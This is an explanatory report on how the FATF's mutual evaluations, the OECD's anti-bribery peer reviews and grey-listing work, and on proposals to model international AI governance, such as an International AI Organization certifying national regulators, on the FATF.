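# Peer-Review Evaluations of National AI Governance on the Model of the Financial Action Task Force

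## What is a mutual evaluation, and how does the FATF carry one out?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its members check one another's compliance through mutual evaluations. Officials from several countries examine another country's laws and enforcement, and the whole membership then debates and adopts their report. Under some proposals for international AI governance, governments would similarly assess one another's AI rules instead of submitting to audits by a central international body.

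The method addresses the difficulty of checking how other countries enforce their laws. Dirty money goes where the checks are weakest, so a country can make its own banks identify every customer and still receive criminal funds that entered the system through a laxer country. After its February 2026 meeting, the FATF (2026) announced a study of how criminals exploit such gaps between national rules involving offshore cryptocurrency firms. Every strict country therefore has a stake in how the others enforce their laws. But states largely regard policing, courts and bank supervision as their own business, and few governments like to open them to an outside inspectorate.

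In a peer review, officials of other states assess one state's policies, and the whole group discusses and adopts the result. In a central audit, the staff or appointed auditors of an international organisation assess the state. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' oversight of aviation safety in this way, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

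The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989. The FATF has no founding treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are soft law, meaning that states commit to them politically but are not bound by them under international law. Under them, countries should, for instance, make money laundering a crime and require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. The FATF itself has only 40 members, according to Singapore Law Watch, but regional sister bodies extend the standards to more countries. GIABA (2026) covers West Africa and has its own evaluation procedures; other bodies cover Asia and the Pacific, or the Middle East and North Africa. Together, the FATF and these bodies form what the FATF (2026) calls its Global Network, which includes more than 200 jurisdictions.

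### One evaluation from start to finish

A complete evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to *Mutual Evaluations*, a public FATF guide to the process. The October 2024 version of the FATF's detailed rulebook (FATF, 2024) sets out the steps almost week by week. The FATF amended the rulebook again in June 2026.

The FATF's President appoints the assessors, normally at least seven months before they travel, and the assessed country has no say in the choice. A team usually has five or six members, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. All have passed a training course, and they must sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose conflicts of interest. The assessors are lent by their own governments. Every FATF member must contribute a minimum number of them, and a member that has not done so by June 2031, when the current round ends, must pay a charge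 for the shortfall. According to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), the team that visited Singapore in 2025 came from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, the People's Bank of China, India's Department of Revenue, Indonesia's financial intelligence agency, New Zealand's Ministry of Justice and the British Treasury.

The first stage is a desk review of the country's laws. Seven months before the assessors' visit, the country sends in a questionnaire explaining how its rules meet each Recommendation. The assessors mark every criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met, counting only measures that will be in force by the end of the visit. The country receives a first draft about five months before the visit and a second, with provisional ratings, three months before. It has three weeks to respond to each draft.

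Meanwhile the team decides which areas to examine most closely. It writes a scoping note on the country's main risks, starting from the country's own account of them and adding earlier reports and outside sources. The team tries to agree on the note with the country but has the final decision. The secretariat, the FATF's permanent staff, also invites members and regional bodies to describe how well or badly the country has cooperated with them in real cases. The country sees these comments and may reply. Outside auditors would struggle to match this part of a peer review, because the police and prosecutors of other states know from experience whether the country answers requests for evidence.

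The on-site visit lasts 13 to 16 working days on average, nine or ten of them filled with meetings. The assessors meet government agencies, including operational staff, as well as banks and other private firms. They can ask to meet the firms without officials present if an official might inhibit the conversation. The visit is mostly about whether the system works, and laws are a minor topic by this stage. In the last two or three days the team agrees on preliminary ratings, and it gives the country a written summary of its main findings at the closing meeting.

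The debate takes place at least 29 weeks after the visit. In between, the country comments on two drafts of the report. The assessors must explain how they used the information it supplied, and state clearly where they are unwilling to change their minds and why. Reviewers, usually three and from countries other than the assessors', check the second draft for errors and for consistency with earlier FATF decisions. They can criticise the report but not change it. Singapore's reviewers came from Finland, Israel and the World Bank. At least nine weeks before the debate, the assessors and the country's officials meet in person to try to resolve their remaining disagreements.

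The debate takes place in the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, which is held three times a year. Beforehand, a working group reduces the delegations' comments to a list of usually five and at most seven issues, and the discussion takes three or four hours. The assessors' findings and ratings stand unless the members reach a consensus to overrule them, and the assessed country has no vote. A single unconvinced member can therefore prevent an upgrade, even if friendly governments argue for it.

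After adoption, the secretariat circulates the report throughout the network for two weeks. If two or more parties raise the same serious concern about its quality, and the working group agrees that the concern could damage the FATF's credibility, the matter goes back to the plenary. Otherwise the FATF publishes the report, normally within six weeks. Singapore's report took nearly twice as long. The plenary adopted it in mid-February 2026, and the FATF published it on 6 May.

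Mutual evaluation is only partly peer review. The secretariat drafts the legal annex from the assessors' analysis and advises everyone on how past plenaries have interpreted the standards. In Singapore's evaluation, five staff members, three from the FATF and two from its Asia/Pacific sister body, supported the six assessors. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) led the evaluation of Austria, which the plenary adopted at the same meeting as Singapore's. Under the rules, the IMF or the World Bank is expected to lead five or six evaluations of members in each round. These evaluations come close to a central audit, but the peers still make the final decision, because the report counts as a mutual evaluation only once the plenary has approved it.

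### Ratings and the burden of proof

Every report contains two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance, or whether a country has the laws, powers and institutions that the standard requires. The country is rated on each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The second set covers effectiveness, or whether those laws and institutions produce the intended results. The FATF grades effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", such as the recovery of criminal assets.

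In both sets the burden of proof is on the country, whose government must show with statistics, case files and other evidence that its system works. If the government misses the deadlines, the plenary may defer the report, or the assessors may finish it with whatever information they have.

Singapore shows what the grades look like in practice. It was one of the first countries to go through the FATF's fifth round of evaluations, which began in 2024. On technical compliance it did well, with 24 Recommendations compliant, 14 largely compliant and two partially compliant. On effectiveness the results were more mixed:

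| Immediate outcome | Singapore's rating, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment, coordination and policy | Substantial |
| 2. International cooperation | Substantial |
| 3. Supervision of the financial and virtual asset sectors | Substantial |
| 4. Supervision of non-financial businesses | Substantial |
| 5. Transparency about who really owns companies and trusts | Moderate |
| 6. Financial intelligence | Substantial |
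| 7. Money laundering investigations and prosecutions | Moderate |
| 8. Asset recovery | Substantial |
| 9. Terrorist financing investigations and prosecutions | Substantial |
| 10. Preventive measures and sanctions against terrorist financing | Moderate |
| 11. Sanctions against the financing of weapons proliferation | Moderate |

The seventh outcome is the most instructive because the assessors found weaknesses that a check of the law alone would have missed. Singapore's money laundering offence earned the top grade for technical compliance. Police opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years, according to the FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), the summary that accompanied the report. But over 80 per cent of those cases began with complaints from victims of online fraud. The assessors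 found far fewer investigations into corruption, tax crime and laundering through trade, which were also high risks for such a financial centre. Prosecutors won convictions in 82 per cent of cases, but mostly against low-level "money mules" who lend out their bank accounts, and the penalties were low.

The burden of proof also affected Singapore's evaluation. Its supervisors had made a very large number of checks on banks and other financial firms, but nobody could establish how many of them dealt with sanctions against terrorist financing. The assessors recorded the figure as unknown and judged the coverage inadequate. Overall, they praised the regime as competent and coordinated, but added that it "must be sharper in producing demonstrable and consistent risk-based results".

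Grades can also fall because the standards have changed. After its previous evaluation, in 2016, Singapore was upgraded on the two Recommendations about the ownership of companies and trusts. The FATF has since tightened both, and in 2026 Singapore dropped back to partially compliant on each. Under the rulebook, a country is assessed against the standards as they stand on the date its legal submission is due. Later amendments are considered in the follow-up.

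### What the fifth round changed

The FATF designed the new round to be quicker and to focus more on results. Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average, according to a 2022 FATF handout on the reform; this one is to take six. Assessors must concentrate on a country's largest risks, so that a government cannot get credit for easy convictions in minor areas. They also judge the supervision of banks separately from that of non-financial businesses, such as estate agents and company formation agents. In the desk review, assessors now reopen only those Recommendations where the country has changed its rules or the FATF has changed the standard, unless they find reason to doubt an old rating.

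The other large change is to follow-up, as each report now comes with a roadmap of "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three for any outcome with a moderate or low rating. The FATF's President sends the roadmap to the responsible minister. The rules the FATF (2022) adopted for the round give countries three years to deal with the actions. Singapore received twelve, three for each of its four moderate ratings. One is to pursue local company directors and professional intermediaries who help launderers, and another is to introduce sentencing guidelines specific to money laundering.

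The ratings determine how closely the FATF monitors a country between evaluations. The default is regular follow-up, in which the country mostly reports on its own progress after three years. In enhanced follow-up, experts from other members analyse that progress. A country is placed in enhanced follow-up if it has at least one low or six moderate ratings for effectiveness, or if it is rated non-compliant on at least one Recommendation or partially compliant on at least five. Singapore spent the years after 2016 in enhanced follow-up and has now moved to regular follow-up, two moderate ratings short of the threshold for enhanced follow-up.

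If a member in enhanced follow-up has not largely completed its roadmap after three years, the FATF first sends a high-level mission to meet the member's ministers. If that does not help, the FATF issues a formal statement that the member falls short of the standards, and the plenary can raise the question of suspending or ending its membership.

### How a country gets onto the lists, and off them

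The worst results lead to a separate track, under a committee that the FATF calls the International Co-operation Review Group. The plenary refers a country to this group if its report meets any one of four tests:

- 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations are partially compliant or non-compliant.
- Three or more of six core Recommendations have one of those two grades. The six cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism-related sanctions, checks on customers, record keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
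- Effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- Effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes.

A country can also end up there by staying outside the network or by blocking timely publication of its report. Any delegation may nominate a country based on direct and specific knowledge, for instance that it persistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators.

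After referral, the group gives priority to FATF members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits) exceeds 10 billion dollars. Smaller and poorer countries usually wait in a pool, where their regional body monitors them. A priority country then has an observation period in which to work through its roadmap, usually one year, or two for the least developed countries. If it has not largely completed the roadmap by the end of that period, the group draws up a revised one with deadlines and asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the plenary adopts the revised roadmap, the country appears on the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list.

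The black list, officially the list of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action, is for countries that refuse the commitment or fail to keep it. The FATF asks its members to have their banks apply extra checks to business with such a country and, if nothing improves, calls for countermeasures. The FATF has no legal sanctions of its own, and much of the force of both lists comes from banks and investors who treat a listed country as riskier. A public statement requires consensus in the plenary, which helps the country at this stage, although the same rule worked against it in the debate over ratings. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported three countries on the black list at the end of October 2026: Iran and North Korea, for which the FATF calls for countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it asks only for the extra checks.

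To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its action plan and then receive another visit. At least five people from the review group's regional panel go, normally for two days, and meet a minister, officials and private firms. They check that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. The FATF then uses their report to decide whether to remove the country from the list.

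Monaco went through this recently. It had been on the grey list since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later its reforms received a preliminary pass, but the on-site check was still to come (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). The FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vietnam stayed on the list, and the FATF put it on notice for the slow pace of its reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

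## Does review by other governments change what a country does?

Governments reviewed one another's policies long before they applied the method to money laundering. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, conducts dozens of such reviews a year, on subjects from economic policy to foreign aid. Unlike the FATF's reviews, none of them leads to a list that warns banks about a country. Comparing the two records therefore gives some idea of what peer scrutiny can do alone and what a financial threat adds.

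### Peer review at the OECD

According to Pagani's *Peer Review*, an OECD peer review is meant to help the country under review improve its policies and comply with agreed standards. In a typical review, one or more other countries act as examiners, the OECD's secretariat gathers information and drafts a report, and the members debate the report with officials of the country under review.

Peer reviews divide the work between peers and staff in different ways. The OECD's procedure for reviews of foreign aid has a staff member draft the report (OECD 2007). In the OECD committee that reviews members' economies, the examiners now do little more than open the discussion, according to *Peer review in the context of regional integration* (2019), an Australian Treasury paper. That committee has met more than a thousand times, and its delegates can question a country as a group. A newer body may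 have to rely more on a few designated examiners.

Some reviews mainly help officials learn from one another, and some support a reform that the government already wants. In others, as *Peer review in the context of regional integration* puts it, the reviewers want a country to do something that it does not want to do. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery regularly deals with these hard cases.

The Group monitors the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which requires countries to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. The convention is a binding treaty, unlike the FATF's Recommendations, but governments have a strong motive to neglect it. A country that prosecutes its own exporters may lose contracts to competitors from countries that do not prosecute theirs.

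*Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (Jongen 2021) describes how the Group has made its reviews more demanding in four phases. Phase 1 covers only the text of a country's laws, without a visit. In Phase 2, examiners spend about a week in the country to see how it applies those laws. Phase 3 examines whether prosecutors investigate and punish bribery, and Phase 4, which began in 2016, also covers problems specific to each country. Two other countries supply the lead examiners. Under the OECD's procedure for Phase 4, the country answers a standard questionnaire and a supplementary one, and the examiners visit for two to four days. The examiners and the secretariat then draft a report. The full Group debates the draft, adopts the report and issues a press release.

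The Group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block them. A country also cannot easily escape monitoring. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page lists Russia as suspended since April 2022, except from monitoring. If a country does badly, the Group can refuse to move it on to the next phase, write to its minister, send a high-level mission or publish a critical statement. It can also order the country to repeat the review, which ties up officials in several ministries. One delegate told Jongen that a repeat would be "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us".

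The results are uneven. By the end of 2024 the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). But 16 of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind, and the number of individuals receiving criminal sanctions had fallen from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22. It is also unclear from these totals how many cases the Group itself brought about. The United States, for example, had its own law against foreign bribery from 1977 and spent years lobbying other countries for the convention.

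Some members ignore the Group. Italy gives bribe-payers a defence if they report the people they bribed, but its courts cannot prosecute foreign officials, so both sides may go free. According to an article in the National Law Review, the Group objected repeatedly, but Italy took no steps to change the rule. Even the United States, the convention's main sponsor, has wavered. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* reports that American enforcement fell in 2025 after the Justice Department paused it, although the department has since said that enforcement will continue under new guidelines.

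Companies have reason to hide bribes, so it is harder to establish whether they pay fewer. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky used a survey experiment among foreign firms in Vietnam to study this. Firms from countries in the convention reduced their bribery relative to others. But according to *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary from Duke University, firms from other countries bribed more, enough to cancel the reduction. A review system can therefore change its members' behaviour without reducing the underlying problem, if competitors outside it take up the business.

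### Britain and the BAE inquiry

The Group faced a hard test after 14 December 2006, when Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into the arms manufacturer BAE Systems over its sales to Saudi Arabia. The government cited national security. According to the OECD (2007), the Group repeated its "serious concerns" about the decision in March 2007 and ordered a further examination of Britain. Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) reports that the government admitted in June that the Group had not received key information about the case. Reviewers who depend on a government for information cannot easily tell what it has left out.

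Campaigners went to court over the decision to cancel the BAE investigation and won in April 2008, but the House of Lords overturned the ruling in July, according to CAAT's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008). In October the Group adopted a scathing report. Transparency International complained in *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) that Britain had promised a law against foreign bribery in June 2000 and was still promising one eight years later. Dawn's *UK slammed over laws to curb bribery* (2008) reports that Britain had not successfully prosecuted one company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the convention.

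Parliament finally passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. Jongen attributes the Act to the Group's threat to blacklist British companies, but the dates support this only in part. The newspaper article Jongen cites for the threat appeared in January 2011, after the Act had passed and while the government was delaying its entry into force. The threat may explain why the Act took effect in July 2011, but it cannot explain the vote in Parliament, which owed more to the scandal and to years of earlier criticism. Britain has since ranked high for enforcement, although the Saudi inquiry stayed closed.

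The same pattern appears in Jongen's survey of 74 delegates and OECD staff. About 76 per cent thought the Group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and 90 per cent of the delegates felt under pressure to carry out its recommendations. But their colleagues in other ministries, who did not take part in the Group, at times felt less bound by what it had agreed. One delegate said the best hope was a large bribery scandal, after which governments move quickly. The Group's recommendations are then ready to use. Jongen makes no claim about cause. The survey measured the perceptions of people who take part in the reviews and may think well of their own work.

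### What grey-listing does

The FATF can threaten a country financially as well as embarrass it. The political scientist Julia Morse uses the term "market enforcement" for the process in which banks and investors treat a listing as a sign of risk, lend or invest less, and so push the government towards reform. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that this works when the organisation is a credible judge of policy and the countries it monitors compete for capital. Morse followed 39 countries, ten of them grey-listed, from 2010 to 2015, and found that listing was associated with a fall of around 15 per cent in money flowing in through banks. Listed countries were also quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

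In the best-known estimate, IMF staff members Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that capital inflows fell on average by 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Their paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Estimated separately, direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, investment in shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and bank loans and other flows by 3.6 per cent. The 7.6 per cent is a share of quarterly GDP, so a fall of that size lasting one quarter would equal about 2 per cent of annual GDP.

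All such estimates are hard to interpret because the FATF does not list countries at random. A government that cannot control money laundering may also be failing in other ways that frighten investors. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning technique, the lasso, to choose which influences to control for from a long list that included growth and credit ratings. The lasso can control only for influences that someone has measured. They also found that money began to leave some countries a few quarters before the listing. They suggest that local investors expected the listing, but the outflow could also mean that a crisis was already under way.

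*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, partly avoids this problem by comparing flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision, since slow-moving troubles should be much the same on both sides of that date. This comparison gives an estimated drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The study's other methods give falls of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF staff's figure.

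Other researchers doubt that there is any general effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the market explanation, and their later work re-examined Morse's data. Gaps in the economic statistics had left Morse's main regression with only 656 quarterly observations. When they used 2,680 observations, the fall in bank flows shrank to about 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no systematic harm to direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. They argue that a warning about a whole country adds little to what banks learn from dozens of competing lists and detailed risk profiles of individual clients.

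This null result does not rule out serious damage to particular countries. It also leaves open whether listing changes policy, because governments act on what they fear will happen. Industry groups and officials in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for reform because they feared the lists. By 2022 the FATF had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. On this evidence, listing does change what governments do, even if the financial harm is smaller than most of them believe. A new organisation that copied the lists would first have to make governments fear being listed.

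### Better laws, weaker results

The FATF (2022) has also counted what its fourth round of evaluations found, using reports on 120 jurisdictions:

| Share of ratings in the top two grades | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

In 2012 the overall figure for technical compliance was 36 per cent. The FATF credits its evaluations and follow-up with the improvement since then, but it is judging its own work, and a comparison of two dates without a control group cannot prove the cause. The timing of reforms is better evidence. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their national risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and for more than half it was their first. The coming evaluation probably explains why so many did so then.

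The gap between countries' technical and effectiveness ratings is real, though the method exaggerates it. The FATF updated the technical ratings whenever a country improved its laws after its evaluation, but left the effectiveness ratings unchanged. Still, only 10 per cent of countries supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 9 per cent did well at revealing who really owns companies.

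Critics conclude that many governments pass laws for show, and the FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a literature review from the anti-corruption research centre U4, cites a United Nations office that saw some countries rush laws through under threat of sanctions, then retreat because they lacked money, expertise or political will. The FATF responded by introducing effectiveness ratings and later by building the current round's follow-up around results. These changes make empty laws easier to detect, but a low rating will not provide trained investigators to a government that has none.

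### Who pays for a listing, and who decides?

Banks sometimes respond to a listing by dropping a whole class of customers instead of checking each one, which is called de-risking. U4 reports that Australian and American banks closed accounts in Vanuatu after the FATF grey-listed it. Commentators on Myanmar warned that its blacklisting in 2022 would hurt ordinary citizens and local charities more than the military regime. The FATF replies that its standards require banks to weigh the risk of each customer, and it tells banks in its grey-list notices not to cut off entire classes. But the FATF cannot easily disown this side effect, because the lists put pressure on countries by making banks wary of them.

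Poorer countries also receive most of the listings and have the least say in them. The FATF's standards apply to some 200 jurisdictions, but its members are mostly high-income countries, and South Africa is the only African member. Other countries take part through regional bodies, which can attend the plenary but have no part in its decisions. After the FATF grey-listed Morocco in 2021, local experts asked why Luxembourg, with its reputation for money laundering, was not on the list.

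Poorer countries have fewer trained staff and get lower effectiveness ratings in the table, which explains part of the imbalance. The FATF has issued guidance for these countries, and it now prioritizes members and rich countries when deciding whose failings to pursue. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson defends the restricted membership, arguing that giving every country an equal vote might weaken the standards. His argument supports keeping the rules strict, but it offers little to a country that had no part in writing them.

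Some critics think the process is political. David Lewis, formerly the FATF's top official, said after leaving that member governments constantly pressed the secretariat to hire their own people. Some commentators saw Myanmar's blacklisting as punishment for the junta. In its defence, the FATF can point to serious weaknesses in Myanmar's evaluation and to its published numerical tests for referral. The tests limit discretion at the start of the process, but governments make the final listing decision in private, and outsiders can do little to check their reasons.

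The United States is a good test of whether powerful members get lenient treatment. In 2006 the FATF found that American states let people form companies without revealing who owned them. Ten years later little had changed, and the FATF gave the United States the lowest grade for both its rules on company ownership and their effectiveness. In January 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. Reporting began in January 2024, and that March the FATF raised its rating of the rules from non-compliant to largely compliant. A year later the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so most of the companies the law had covered no longer had to report.

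The assessors gave the FATF's most powerful member the worst available grades and published them, but the consequences were lenient. America's other ratings kept it from meeting any of the tests for referral, because the tests count failures across the whole system and give no extra weight to one large gap in the world's biggest financial centre. The FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, but never a member of the G7. Even if America were grey-listed, investors would be unlikely to abandon the dollar.

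Christina Skinner, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, raises another objection, that international networks of regulators lack democratic accountability. It applies to strong and weak countries alike. Unelected officials agree on standards abroad, and legislators then come under pressure to adopt them. The FATF has no founding treaty for a parliament to ratify, and U4 notes that it offers no formal way to dispute the plenary's decisions. Defenders can answer that the standards are soft law and that national parliaments still have to pass the legislation. That is a fair answer for Congress, which took 15 years to act, but a weaker one for a small country that expects to lose its banking links if it refuses. Researchers associated with the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, have proposed an ombudsman to investigate complaints against the FATF.

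### When peer review has worked

Peer review can help bring about reform even where a government is divided over it, as governments usually are. This qualifies one delegate's remark to Jongen that "at the end of the day, it is all about political will." In Britain and the United States, some officials and campaigners wanted reform for years while others resisted it. Repeated criticism from abroad gave the reformers an argument and a list of specific defects to fix, which they could use once a scandal or a friendlier legislature gave them a chance to act. For this to work, reviewers need to return repeatedly and do the detailed work before that chance comes.

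The reviewers must also be free to criticise. Neither the Working Group nor the FATF lets the assessed country veto its report, and both let delegates argue at length. Jongen notes that the World Trade Organization's trade reviews, which leave less room for discussion, produce milder assessments. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that in the United Nations' human rights reviews, strategic partners criticise one another less often but take each other's criticism more seriously.

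Reluctant governments have mostly acted when they expected consequences for refusing, such as a repeat review, lost investment or trouble for their exporters. Pressure therefore works best on countries that need foreign capital or the goodwill of their peers, and least on the largest economies. It has also been much more effective at producing laws than prosecutions. A legislature can satisfy the reviewers with one vote, while enforcement takes money, skilled staff and a willingness to pursue powerful companies year after year.

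## Who has proposed this for AI, and what exactly did they propose?

The main proposals to apply the FATF model to AI date from around 2023, when governments and AI companies were calling for new international institutions. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, found that a significant part of the literature refers instead to some kind of "IAEA for AI", after the agency that carries out nuclear inspections. The review lists the FATF among the bodies that coordinate national rules, alongside ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits how states regulate shipping.

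Four proposals draw on the FATF more directly. The closest to peer review is *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a short 2023 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed design, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines an Advanced AI Governance Organization but leaves many of its powers open. Var Shankar argues in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that the FATF's history could guide the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023 to put guardrails on advanced AI.

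| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who assesses | What they assess | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (SCSP) | Member states and large AI companies, by weighted vote | Peers, chosen in some unspecified way | National regulators | Political pressure; companies and investors may pull back |
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | The organisation, with regulators and companies | The organisation | A country's AI laws, its capacity to enforce them and probably the results | No certificate, and so limits on trade in AI and chips |
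| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | The organisation | Left open | Left open | Possibly less access to AI, computing power or export markets |
| Hiroshima Process on FATF lines (Shankar) | The G7, later a wider group | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly limits on access to AI or cloud computing |

The two academic papers are not independent, because Robert Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie worked on both. Both teams also included employees of companies such a body would indirectly regulate, among them Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

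### Peer review with companies as voting members

SCSP wanted its forum to deal with three problems: criminals and terrorists misusing generative AI, harms such as discrimination by biased systems, and governments using AI against one another, for instance in influence operations. It ruled out a treaty because ratification is difficult and many politicians distrust international institutions. The forum's standards would instead be soft law, which national regulators would implement.

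The forum would start with the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and add any other country that is home to a generative AI company above some computing threshold. SCSP gave the United Arab Emirates as an example. SCSP wanted to include China, partly to keep it from forming a rival group with different rules. Companies above the threshold would also be full voting members, while academics and civil society groups would only advise.

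The states would hold two-thirds of the votes and the companies one-third. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote. SCSP did not say how the companies would divide their third. If they split it equally, a country that hosted half of them would have about a third of all votes and its companies another sixth. Together they would control about half, or slightly less because of the one-vote minimum for other states. The United States would probably gain the most from this rule. States would pay most of the budget in line with their votes, and companies would pay a smaller part in line with their market value.

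Two sentences of the memo describe the peer review. A review of national regulators, similar to those of the FATF and the Financial Stability Board (a G20 body that coordinates financial regulation), would put political pressure on members to follow the common rules. Members that fell short would be seen as riskier, and businesses might leave or investors might hold back. SCSP cited the effect of grey-listing on foreign investment in Pakistan as a precedent.

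SCSP did not say who would choose the reviewers, whether they would visit the country or grade it, or who would adopt their report. The last gap is the most troubling because companies would have votes. If adoption were up to all full members, an AI company could vote on whether its own regulator was strict enough. Only governments and a few intergovernmental bodies are members of the FATF, so banks have no vote on how well a country supervises them.

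The forum's three aims also differ in how well they suit peer review. Governments could plausibly check one another's measures against criminal misuse, since nearly all of them want to prevent it. They are much less likely to agree on what counts as legitimate AI-generated speech during an election, another subject SCSP gave the forum. The Institute for Law & AI cites research by von Ingersleben, which found that technical experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, but that their governments are far less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

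### Certification by an international organisation

The IAIO would certify that a country's regulatory system, rather than a firm or product, meets an agreed standard, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Trager and colleagues limited the proposal to civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. They were mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which could endanger public safety.

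To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues added that the assessment would probably also test whether the system achieves a defined set of outcomes, as the FATF does with its 11 immediate outcomes. They did not say what the outcomes for AI should be. They were more specific about the laws, and suggested that the standards could require each country to license three things:

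- **Frontier models** trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ computing operations. Before training began, the developer would tell its national regulator about the planned data, methods and hardware, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The regulator would be able to check that the training had really run on the declared hardware, and would also control how the developer released the model.
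- **AI firms** that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A firm would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres** with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would account for every chip they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed firms or projects.

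Trager and colleagues offered these numbers as examples and expected them to change as algorithms improved, which they would have to do quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would need only about a thirtieth as many three years later. A country that enforced the original threshold perfectly could therefore still miss models as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover.

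Like the FATF, the IAIO would examine a country's laws and enforcement and use economic pressure. But the IAIO would certify countries itself, without assessors from other governments, so its process would be a central audit, closer to ICAO's than to the FATF's mutual evaluations.

The proposal would keep international inspectors at a distance from AI companies. National regulators would supervise the companies and pass on only what the IAIO needed to judge the country's system. Trager and colleagues wanted this "firewall" because inspectors with access to the leading laboratories could learn their algorithms and training methods, and because some governments might use monitoring to study their rivals' best firms. The worry about secrets is real, though AI companies also have their own reasons to like this arrangement. It applies even more strongly to peer review, because an assessor lent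 by a rival government would return to work for that government afterwards.

Poorer countries would get more help than the FATF gives them. A state that could not afford its own technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to penalise those companies itself. This would create a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would be certifying a system that depended on its own work. Trager and colleagues assign certification and company monitoring to separate parts of the organisation, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

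They left the IAIO's legal form open. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies, although their outline of the regime describes a non-profit. Its board might reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. They hoped a summit could start the process and governments would agree on the structure within six months.

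Trager and colleagues cited the rise in countries' technical compliance under the FATF as evidence that such a system can work, but acknowledged that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. They did not mention the much lower ratings for effectiveness, which matter more for a certificate meant to show that rules are enforced.

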